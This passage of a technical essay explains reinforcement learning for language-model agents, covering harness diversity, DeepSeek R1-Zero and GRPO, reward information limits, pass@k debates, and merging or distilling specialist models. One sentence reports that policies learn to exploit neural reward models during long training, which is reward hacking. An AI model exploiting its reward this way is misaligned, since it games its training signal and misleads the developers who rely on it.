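| Claude Code | 46.0 | 49.6 |

These scores are for a model with 30 billion parameters on held-out office-style tasks. Training on varied combinations barely lowered its score on the standard harness and raised its score on the unseen combinations by more than 10 points. The unseen combinations reuse parts from training, so the harder test is Claude Code, a commercial harness from outside the set, where the gain was 3.6 points. A smaller model did worse when trained on all 243 combinations than when trained on the selected 18 for the same number of steps, possibly because it had too little practice with each.

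Training with a single harness can even lower a model's score. On a set of harder professional tasks in Claude Code, the smaller model scored 6.8% before reinforcement learning, 5.8% after training with the standard harness, and 14.8% after training with 18 harnesses.

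## DeepSeek-R1 and sparse reward on a pretrained language model

EnvScaler's rewards considerably improved a model with 8 billion parameters but barely improved one with 1.7 billion. A sparse reward can only strengthen what an agent already does occasionally, so the result depends heavily on the starting model. The best-known demonstration came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language model R1-Zero learned to solve competition mathematics from a verifier's checks of its answers, without worked solutions to imitate.

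R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network trained to predict the next token on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the base model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, before it had received any reward. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries. The base model already succeeded often enough to learn without novelty bonuses, which agents needed in Montezuma's Revenge because they so rarely reached the key by chance.

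DeepSeek credits the pretraining data for R1-Zero's success. The data included a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, so the base model, V3-Base, could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. DeepSeek also found answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. Because R1-Zero relied on this pretraining, it is not evidence for learning from reward alone.

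### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. The policy writes G answers, and a verifier gives each one a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

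DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed by the time it learned from the later batches. GRPO limits the effect of this with a ratio, ρ_i, which is the probability of answer i under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each answer, the training maximises

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

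where clip keeps the ratio between the two limits. Once a good answer has become more than 1 + ε times as probable as before, making it even more probable brings no further gain. A small penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

PPO limits its updates in the same way, but it usually gets its baseline from a value network, as IMPALA does. For a language model, that network is often about as large as the policy, and it has to predict from a half-finished solution whether the final answer will be right. GRPO needs no value network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline, but it has to generate many answers to every question.

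### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. A program checked correctness by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the model's code. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that policies learn to exploit such networks in long training runs.

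Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model learned to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" more often. Its AIME score jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

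Those scores were remarkable in January 2025, but smaller open models now do about as well. R1-Zero was also much less useful outside mathematics and code. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and it scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, further imitation, and rewards based on human preferences. The model scored only 59.0% on AIME after imitating the first examples, then 74.0% after another round of reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 83.3% on IF-Eval. Checking each attempt at a software engineering task took too long, as it does with office software, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 improved little there.

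The same approach worked less well with a weaker starting model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports DeepSeek's comparison of two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the version trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a smaller model from Xiaomi, with 7 billion parameters, that reached 56.4% by reinforcement learning from its own base model. Xiaomi's training differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that what a model learned in pretraining can matter more than its size.

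### Groups that teach nothing

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every answer equals the average and every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups. A model learns from a group only if its results are mixed. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

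P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With G = 16, this probability is nearly 100% at p = 0.5 and about 15% at p = 0.01. At p = 0.0001 it is 0.16%, so the trainer needs about 625 groups on average, or 10,000 attempts, to get one group that provides a learning signal. An agent typing five random letters into a form that expects "Baker" would need about 740,000 groups.

Larger groups don't reduce the average number of attempts needed per success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a group of 64 contains both successes and failures 47% of the time, roughly three times as often as a group of 16, but it takes four times as many attempts.

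The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a policy that succeeds 99% of the time also gets a mixed group only 15% of the time. The last gains in reliability are therefore slow to learn, because there are few failures to learn from, even though an office that files a thousand claims a month would notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Developers can avoid many wasted attempts by testing the tasks before training, as DeepMind did with XLand. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon, as they describe in *Rufus-Air*. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate 9 million examples, partly to give it enough early successes for sparse rewards to strengthen. They then trained it in several stages of reinforcement learning.

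Training for general tool use began with 10,000 tasks in a thousand synthetic environments. The first filter removed tasks that neither a stronger model nor the initial policy ever solved, since many of these could be broken. The second removed tasks that the current policy solved reliably or never solved. Training on the remaining 2,000 or so tasks raised the success rate on a separate test of customer-service tasks from 74.0% to 83.8%.

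The team filtered questions for a web-search agent even more strictly. They started with 36,614 and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them from memory. The model then tried each remaining question eight times with its search tools. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. The team kept only the questions it answered correctly one to three times, which left about 2,200. Filtering saves training time, but the test with tools took roughly 220,000 attempts, about ten times as many as the training itself, which ran for 40 steps with 512 attempts per step.

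In mathematics and science training, Chang and colleagues continuously filtered the groups, keeping those with an average reward above 0 and at most 0.8. Harder problems came into use as the policy improved, as in XLand.

A very hard problem can look impossible in a short test. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing all eight attempts. For programming, the team instead kept problems that the model had failed on all four trial attempts. Training used 64 attempts per problem, so a problem with a 1% success rate still had a 47% chance of producing a group with both successes and failures.

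### Counting the bits in a reward

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Turing had already noticed that rewards convey very little information. The average information in a pass-or-fail reward is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is exactly 1 at p = 0.5. When the agent nearly always fails, another failure tells the trainer almost nothing.

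| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group of 16 | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.0015 bits |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 15% | 0.08 bits |

In imitation, by contrast, a learner gains more information when it gave the right word a lower probability. If that probability was 0.01, it gains log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. Dwarkesh Patel makes this comparison in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample*. He adds that raising a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On that assumption, an untrained model would spend most of its training at success rates where rewards contain almost no information. Pretraining gets the model past those rates before reinforcement learning starts.

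John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this limit in 2025. If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a very small change to the network should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used LoRA, a method that leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and training changes only B and A. In the smallest version, rank 1, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 version had about 3 million trainable numbers. The rank-1 version learned as well as one in which all the weights could change. When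 the researchers instead trained models to imitate large sets of examples, small LoRA versions had too little capacity.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that a model can learn roughly 3 bits per token during most of its pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit of reward, and an agent working on a task that takes a person an hour and a half may write a million. The agent's reward could therefore contain about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining provides. Ord suspects that, as a result, reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they are trained on without improving them much at others.

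R1-Zero's progress looks surprising given his figures. Its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, but raised its AIME score by 62 points. At 3 bits per token, V3-Base's pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits, some eight million times as many.

This is less surprising if the rewards mainly selected behaviour that the model already had. Choosing one habit out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, even if writing down the habit would take thousands. For example, a model trained on many textbooks can already check an answer before submitting it, so the reward only has to make it do so more often. The LoRA result fits this explanation, though it doesn't measure how much the model learned. Ord accepts that some bits are worth far more than others, since much of the text on the internet is of little use.

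The limit also applies only to the reward, and an agent observes much more. Suppose an expense form rejects a receipt with the message "PDF files only", and the agent converts the file and succeeds. GRPO makes that conversion more likely after that message, so the message affects what the agent learns even though the reward is still only 1. But GRPO doesn't train the agent to predict such messages, so it probably leaves much of their information unused. Patel makes a similar point about an entrepreneur whose company fails. She learns very little from the failure itself and most from what happened along the way.

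Developers can also make the reward more informative. A task in OSWorld 2.0 has 27 checkpoints on average. If the checkpoints count equally, the total score has 28 possible values and could convey up to 4.8 bits. Reporting each checkpoint separately could convey up to 27 bits. Developers who already have a teacher that corrects every token can provide far more information.

Ord's prediction about breadth is harder to test. He recalls that DeepMind's agents usually got worse at learning one Atari game after training on another, but the shared network on DMLab-30 did no worse than thirty separate ones. Chang and colleagues also found that, after tool-use training, their model scored 2 to 3 points higher on science questions and programming problems that stage hadn't covered. These gains are small and could partly be noise, but they suggest that training on one kind of task needn't harm performance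 on others, at least in a model with broad pretraining.

### One reward for a hundred actions

The reward doesn't show which action earned it, which is called the credit assignment problem. In GRPO, all 10,000 tokens of a successful solution get the same advantage, including any errors that the model later corrected. As with the visit to the weather page in the expense-form example, this undeserved credit averages out only over many groups.

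This averaging takes longer as episodes get longer. Suppose only one action in an episode affects the result. The useful part of the update stays the same size whether there are 10 other actions or 100, but the other actions add random changes to the weights, and the variance of these changes grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. With 100 other actions, the trainer therefore needs about ten times as many episodes as with 10 to detect the useful action's effect equally clearly. Each episode also takes longer to run, so the total running time rises even faster.

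Chang and colleagues had a related problem with their search agent, which could make up to 100 tool calls per attempt. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and its grades for the same answer sometimes differed. If one of 16 answers gets 0.1 and the rest get 0, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives that answer an advantage of +3.75, the same as a perfect answer would get among 15 failures, so a small grading error can have as much influence as a real success.

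The team stopped dividing and only subtracted the average, which makes the advantage 0.09 for the first answer and 0.94 for the second. With everything else the same, this version scored between 55.8 and 64.8 in successive tests on held-out questions, while the version that divided scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

Technical failures can also distort training. If 15 attempts succeed and the sixteenth ends because the virtual computer crashed, counting the crash as a failure would strongly discourage whatever the agent had been doing in that attempt. When training programming agents, the team removed such attempts from the group before calculating the average reward.

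Rewarding intermediate steps can ease the credit problem, but for mathematics this usually requires another neural network to score the reasoning, which DeepSeek avoided for the reason already given. A value network can also help by estimating after each step whether success has become more likely. But for a long task with one reward at the end, learning to make that estimate may be nearly as hard as learning the task.

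### New abilities or more reliable old ones

R1-Zero solved many more problems than its base model on the first try. The base model might also have solved them with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem with success rate p contributes

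pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful for a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems even with many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, using several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

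Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also showed that the base model gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could have written them itself. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. However, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

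Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but add no new kinds of reasoning. They suggested that longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction might change the result. *AGPO* (2026) still starts from their conclusion.

Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or the tasks too familiar. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work in which longer training on new kinds of reasoning problems led models to solutions that their base models had not found. But some early claims of progress deserve caution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a small DeepSeek model that had received more reinforcement learning, and found that most were not significantly better than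 the original. One set of reported gains of 10 to 15% disappeared. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so two more correct answers raise the score by almost 7 points.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it probably succeeds often enough that it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike and make it lose rare solutions to other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of this decline.

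They also tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. The trained model could no longer solve a larger number of others, so the total still fell. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when every answer gets the same reward. Chen and colleagues give each wrong answer a reward of −1. If the trainer doesn't subtract the group average, the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has tried, which makes other answers more likely. Most filters, including some in Rufus-Air, discard problems where every attempt failed.

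Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The model may therefore have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems all along, but too rarely to matter in practice.

The line between a new ability and a more reliable old one is also less clear than the dispute makes it seem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps in a solution. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.7%. If practice on shorter tasks raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the long task 37% of the time. Without learning any new step, it can now do a task that it almost never completed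 before. Expense claims and most other office tasks are chains of familiar steps, so this kind of improvement may be enough for much of what the proposal promises.

It won't be enough if the model lacks one of the steps, so Cai and colleagues added a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and had a stronger teacher write solutions to 20 of them. The model learned to imitate these solutions, then continued training with GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 on mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method used only 20 solutions per round, but it needed a teacher that could already solve the problems.

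## DeepSeek-V4 and the combining of specialists into one policy

A teacher model can train a student model by evaluating every token the student writes, as well as by writing solutions for it to imitate. DeepSeek uses this token-by-token evaluation to give one model the skills of many. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two language models trained this way, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion.

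DeepSeek starts from a pretrained base model and trains a separate copy for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each copy first learns to imitate good examples from its domain (supervised fine-tuning) and is then trained with GRPO, using rewards suited to that domain. DeepSeek also varies the penalty on long answers to produce specialists that reason at different lengths. In the last stage, a single student model writes its own answers to prompts from all the domains, with more than ten specialists as its teachers. For each prompt, the specialist in that domain computes the probabilities it assigns to the next token at every point in the student's answer, and the student is trained to match them.

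The previous version, V3.2, used mixed reinforcement learning at this stage, with several domains in one run. DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with distillation, which it says avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers mix domains or merge specialists' weights.

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind trained separate networks on several Atari games, then taught one network to reproduce their choices. Gato later learned hundreds of tasks from recordings made mostly by specialists. But if an expense specialist never forgets a receipt, its recordings never include a form with a missing receipt, so a student that learns only from those recordings doesn't see how to recover. When the student works through its own episodes, it sometimes reaches such a form, and the teacher can show it what to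 do next.

### Three ways to combine two specialists

Suppose a company has trained two specialists from the same base weights θ₀, one for expense forms and another for room bookings. Specialist i has weights θ_i, and its task vector τ_i = θ_i − θ₀ is the change training made to the base weights.

The quickest way to combine them is to merge the weights:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ Σ τ_i

λ sets how much of each change to keep. For example, a unit with two inputs might have base weights (1, 2). Training changed these to (1.4, 2.1) in the expense specialist and (0.8, 2.3) in the bookings specialist, so the task vectors are (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.3). With λ = 1, the merged weights are (1.2, 2.4). If expense forms activate only the first input, with strength 1, the expense specialist's unit outputs 1.4 and the merged unit outputs 1.2. The error of −0.2 comes entirely from the bookings specialist's change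 to the first weight.

In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reduce this error by choosing each layer's weights to reproduce each specialist's outputs as closely as possible on the inputs that specialist receives. If bookings activate only the second input, the weights (1.4, 2.3) reproduce both specialists exactly. If both tasks use the same inputs in the same way, no weights can match both, and the solution is an average.

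Yang and colleagues combined two 7-billion-parameter models, one specialized in mathematics and the other in programming, using answers to 256 training problems per domain and a few GPU-hours per specialist. The combined model averaged 61.1% on seven tests, compared with 59.8% and 53.6% for the two specialists, but it scored 5 points below the mathematics specialist on the 2025 AIME.

The second way is mixed training, which needs no specialists. One policy trains on both tasks in the same run, and each task's verifier scores the episodes from that task. This optimizes the weighted objective J(θ) from the original proposal, with each task weighted by its share of the prompts.

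The third way is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the method in DeepSeek-V4. At every step of the student's own episode, training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student π_θ and the right specialist π_i:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_i) = Σ_a π_θ(a | h_t) log [π_θ(a | h_t) / π_i(a | h_t)]

This divergence is 0 when the two policies match and grows as the student gives more probability to actions the teacher would rarely take. Suppose the student is equally likely to attach a receipt or press "submit", while the expense specialist would attach the receipt 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the student's probability of attaching the receipt rises to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04. The student gets a correction like this at each of its sixty clicks, without needing a verifier. The bookings specialist might choose a different action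 on this screen, but it doesn't score expense forms.

Many developers save computation by looking only at the token that the student chose. In this example, the measured difference would be −0.59 if the student attached the receipt and 1.61 if it pressed "submit". These values average 0.51, but DeepSeek says the shortcut often makes training unstable because they vary so much. *DeepSeek-V4* therefore compares the probabilities of all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Storing them all for every position would take too much memory, so DeepSeek keeps only the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

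### Five domains in a small model

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared these routes on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning it on 14 million examples, the researchers trained five specialists with GRPO for 400 steps each. They trained another copy for 1,000 steps on problems from all five domains together. The table shows one test from each domain and the average of all nine tests.

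| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Merged weights | Distilled | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
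| Average of nine tests | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

Each of the three routes produced a single model that roughly matched the five specialists in their own domains. Mixed training took 10,051 GPU-hours, 58.3% of the 17,230 needed to train the specialists and distill them. Part of the saving came from training for 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. When the researchers limited each specialist to 200 steps to make the budgets similar, mixed training scored 4.15 points higher on average.

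Training in one domain also helped with others. The mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on the GPQA science test, higher than the science specialist. None of the other four specialists got much better at tool use, yet all the combined models beat the tool-use specialist at it. These results are further evidence that gradient interference does little harm when the domains have enough in common.

The merged model's performance depends heavily on how the weights are merged. The model in the table used TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts when specialists move a weight in opposite directions. Averaging the five specialists gave a mean score of 53.7, unsurprisingly, because an average keeps only a fifth of each specialist's change.

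Mixed training made the model much worse at judging its own work, a weakness that the test scores don't show. The researchers asked each model to judge whether its own solutions were correct after reading the full reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 83.3 before reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 81.0 and a merged model 82.3, but the model from mixed training scored only 58.1. An office agent with this weakness could fill in a form as well as the others but be much worse at noticing its own mistakes. The tool-use specialist scored highest, at 91.1, which the researchers attribute to its practice in checking the result of each action before taking the next one.

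### The same average with different strengths

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared all three routes again in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, with the same five domains and models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their starting models had already learned to follow instructions. Merging used the plain formula with λ = 0.6. Every score is an average over 32 attempts.

| Model and test | Before | Specialist in that domain | Merged weights | Mixed training | Distilled |
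|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, average of eight tests | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| 4B, IFBench | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| 8B, average of eight tests | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 19.0 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 37.1 |
| 8B, IFBench | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |

The averages differ by at most 1.4 points for either model, and no method has the highest average for both. But on the 2025 AIME, mixed training beats distillation by 8.6 points in the larger model. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, merging and mixed training lose 4.9 to 9.2 points relative to the specialist, while distillation loses little or nothing.

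To explain this pattern, Wu and colleagues measured the angles between the specialists' task vectors. A cosine of 1 means that two specialists changed the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that their changes are at right angles. In one middle layer, the cosine between mathematics and science was 0.022 for the smaller model and 0.051 for the larger one. For every pair that included instructions or tool use, it was within 0.0023 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.051 means the changes are nearly at right angles, but training on one domain improved the other in the pairs with the higher values. Training the smaller model only on instructions lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points.

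Merging with λ = 0.6 weakens every specialist's contribution. The science and coding specialists make up for this in mathematics, but not in instruction following, where the merged models kept only about 60% of the instruction specialist's gain on IFBench. Mixed training has a similar weakness, because instructions made up 19% of the prompts and training in the other domains didn't improve instruction following. In mathematics, though, the 8-billion-parameter model with mixed training outperformed the specialist, even though it was trained on 25,800 mathematics prompts instead of 38,400.

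Students learned fastest with distillation, making at least 70% of their total gain in the first 100 of 300 steps, because they received a correction at every token. But on average they didn't surpass their teachers. If the teacher gives the right action a probability of 0.9, a student that takes it every time has moved away from its target, and it receives no reward for the improvement. This is a serious limit for a company that wants an agent better than any of its specialists, although a further round of reinforcement learning could follow.

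Distillation was also the most expensive route overall. Training the five small specialists took 5,220 GPU-hours, and distilling them took another 741. Merging them took only minutes. Mixed training took 3,042 hours, 58% as much as the specialists alone. (The 58.3% in *To Mix or To Merge* also counts distillation. Calculated that way, Wu and colleagues' figures are 51% for the smaller model and 56% for the larger.)

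None of the routes seems to have let the smaller model solve problems it couldn't solve before. With one attempt at each AIME problem, the trained models scored 4.5 to 6.9 points higher than the base model. The advantage shrank with more attempts, and at pass@32 none of the three combined models was distinguishable from the base. This matches what Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning on its own. In their tests, learning from DeepSeek-R1 did add new solutions, but here the teachers were specialists trained from the student's own base, so they had few new solutions to pass on. However, with so few AIME problems, this test could miss a small gain.

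### Desktop agents that did better with specialists first

Work on desktop software favours training specialists first. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained UI-TARS, an open model that operates a computer from screenshots, on five professional programs from OSWorld. A language model wrote increasingly difficult tasks for each program. A second model reviewed whole attempts and marked which actions were right and which led to failure, so the reward was denser than a single pass or fail.

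The original model succeeded on 11.3% of the test tasks. Training one agent on all five programs together raised this to 30.6%, while five specialists, each tested on its own program, reached 32.2%. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' successful episodes and continued with reinforcement learning on all five programs. This model reached 34.5%.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, report a similar result for four scientific programs. Their agent has a planner that learns to decide what to do and a fixed executor that turns the plan into clicks. Reinforcement learning on all four programs at once gave disappointing results, so they trained four specialist planners and had a new one imitate about 770 of the specialists' episodes. The new planner outperformed the four specialists. The two papers share several authors and use much the same method, so they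 are not fully independent evidence.

Direct training of a generalist did worse here, possibly because the agent started out weaker. UI-TARS failed nearly nine times in ten, whereas the small Qwen model already scored about 50 on tool use before reinforcement learning. A weak agent produces few good actions to reinforce, and training on a single program may help it get past that stage. Imitating the specialists then raises the generalist's success rate before it trains on everything.

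The specialist-first agent in *SEAgent* also had more training stages than the direct generalist, which may account for some of the 3.9-point difference. Comparisons that stop early can also make mixed training look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues found that it was behind the other routes after 300 steps but closed the gap later.

Mixed training has also fallen short outside desktop tasks. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two answers is better in mathematics, programming and safety. Training on mathematics alone lowered the starting model's accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Models from mixed training did worse than the specialists, and distillation improved the average score by about 5% relative to mixed training. Su and colleagues attribute the weakness of mixed training to interference between domains and a reward that covers only the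 final verdict. The criteria for a good judgement also differ between domains in this task, so training in one domain may help less in another.

### When long answers crowd out short ones

Distillation can also fail when the setup is poor. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from a model with 3 billion parameters, then measured how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept in one model. Ordinary distillation kept 35.6%, mixed training 49.3% and the best merge 71.7%.

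The main problem was that answers differed greatly in length. A mathematics solution might have 10,000 tokens and an answer to a simple instruction 100. If every token counts equally and the student writes one of each, the instruction answer supplies about 1% of the training signal. In the experiment, instructions made up 20.3% of the prompts but 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the updates. The student fell further behind in instructions than in any other domain.

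Gao and colleagues gave each domain a target share of the training signal regardless of answer length, with more weight on domains where the student was still furthest from its teacher. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, because earlier updates had made the stored values outdated. Together, these changes let the student keep 83.4% of the improvement, up from 35.6%. Wu and colleagues didn't see the same loss in instruction following with ordinary distillation, possibly because their models answered without long reasoning.

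An engineer can also combine merging with distillation. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five specialists that work with images, including one that finds buttons and fields on a screen, and used the merged model as the student. It scored 67.6 before distillation, against 58.1 for the base model. Fifty distillation updates raised it to 69.8, close to the 70.9 that the five specialists reached in their own domains. The base model, used as the student instead, reached only 66.5 after the same number of updates. This approach requires specialists from the same base model, because merging weights from unrelated networks would be meaningless.

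### Tasks that none of the teachers covered

A student that matches its teachers on familiar tasks may still do worse than them on harder or broader ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* with a small model and artificial arithmetic problems. The teacher trained on problems that required 11 to 14 operations, and the student learned from it on the same problems. The student gained 93 to 96% of the teacher's improvement over the base model on problems of those lengths, but only 76 to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

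The results were worse for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues trained three specialists with GRPO on different sets of mathematics problems, then distilled each into a fresh copy of the base model. The students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on the two easier tests. On three harder tests, including the AIME, the students scored 8.6 points below the base model and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it. When the researchers combined the specialists, the distilled students lost 11.2 points on the harder tests and models from mixed training lost 15.7.

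The way the researchers grouped the tests exaggerates the teachers' losses. They counted a test as familiar only if all three teachers kept at least 97% of the base model's score, so any test on which a teacher had clearly got worse fell into the other group. A different experiment avoids most of this problem by using Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This larger model generally did better than the student's base on the harder tests, but the student ended 3.0 points below its base on them.

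The training problems were probably too narrow. When 10% of the prompts came from a more varied collection and the rest were still grade-school problems, the larger model's student did better than the base on all five tests. Broader training may also explain why Wu and colleagues found no loss in two untrained abilities, factual recall and reasoning over long documents. Their students practised in five domains, with difficult problems in mathematics and science.

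Combining two skills in one task was harder. Wang and colleagues distilled a coding teacher and a long-document teacher into one student, which improved at each skill separately. On questions about large collections of code, which require both skills, the student scored 44%, the same as the base model, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such pairs of skills, the student's score on the combined tasks was 24% lower, in relative terms, than the best teacher's. Models from mixed training did slightly worse than the student.

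This is a problem for an office agent. The expense claim task in OSWorld 2.0 requires it to read a long policy, search emails and fill in a form, and training it on each skill separately may not teach it to do all three together. Developers could add whole expense claims to the training tasks, but they can't cover every combination of skills that a customer might need.

### Adding a task later

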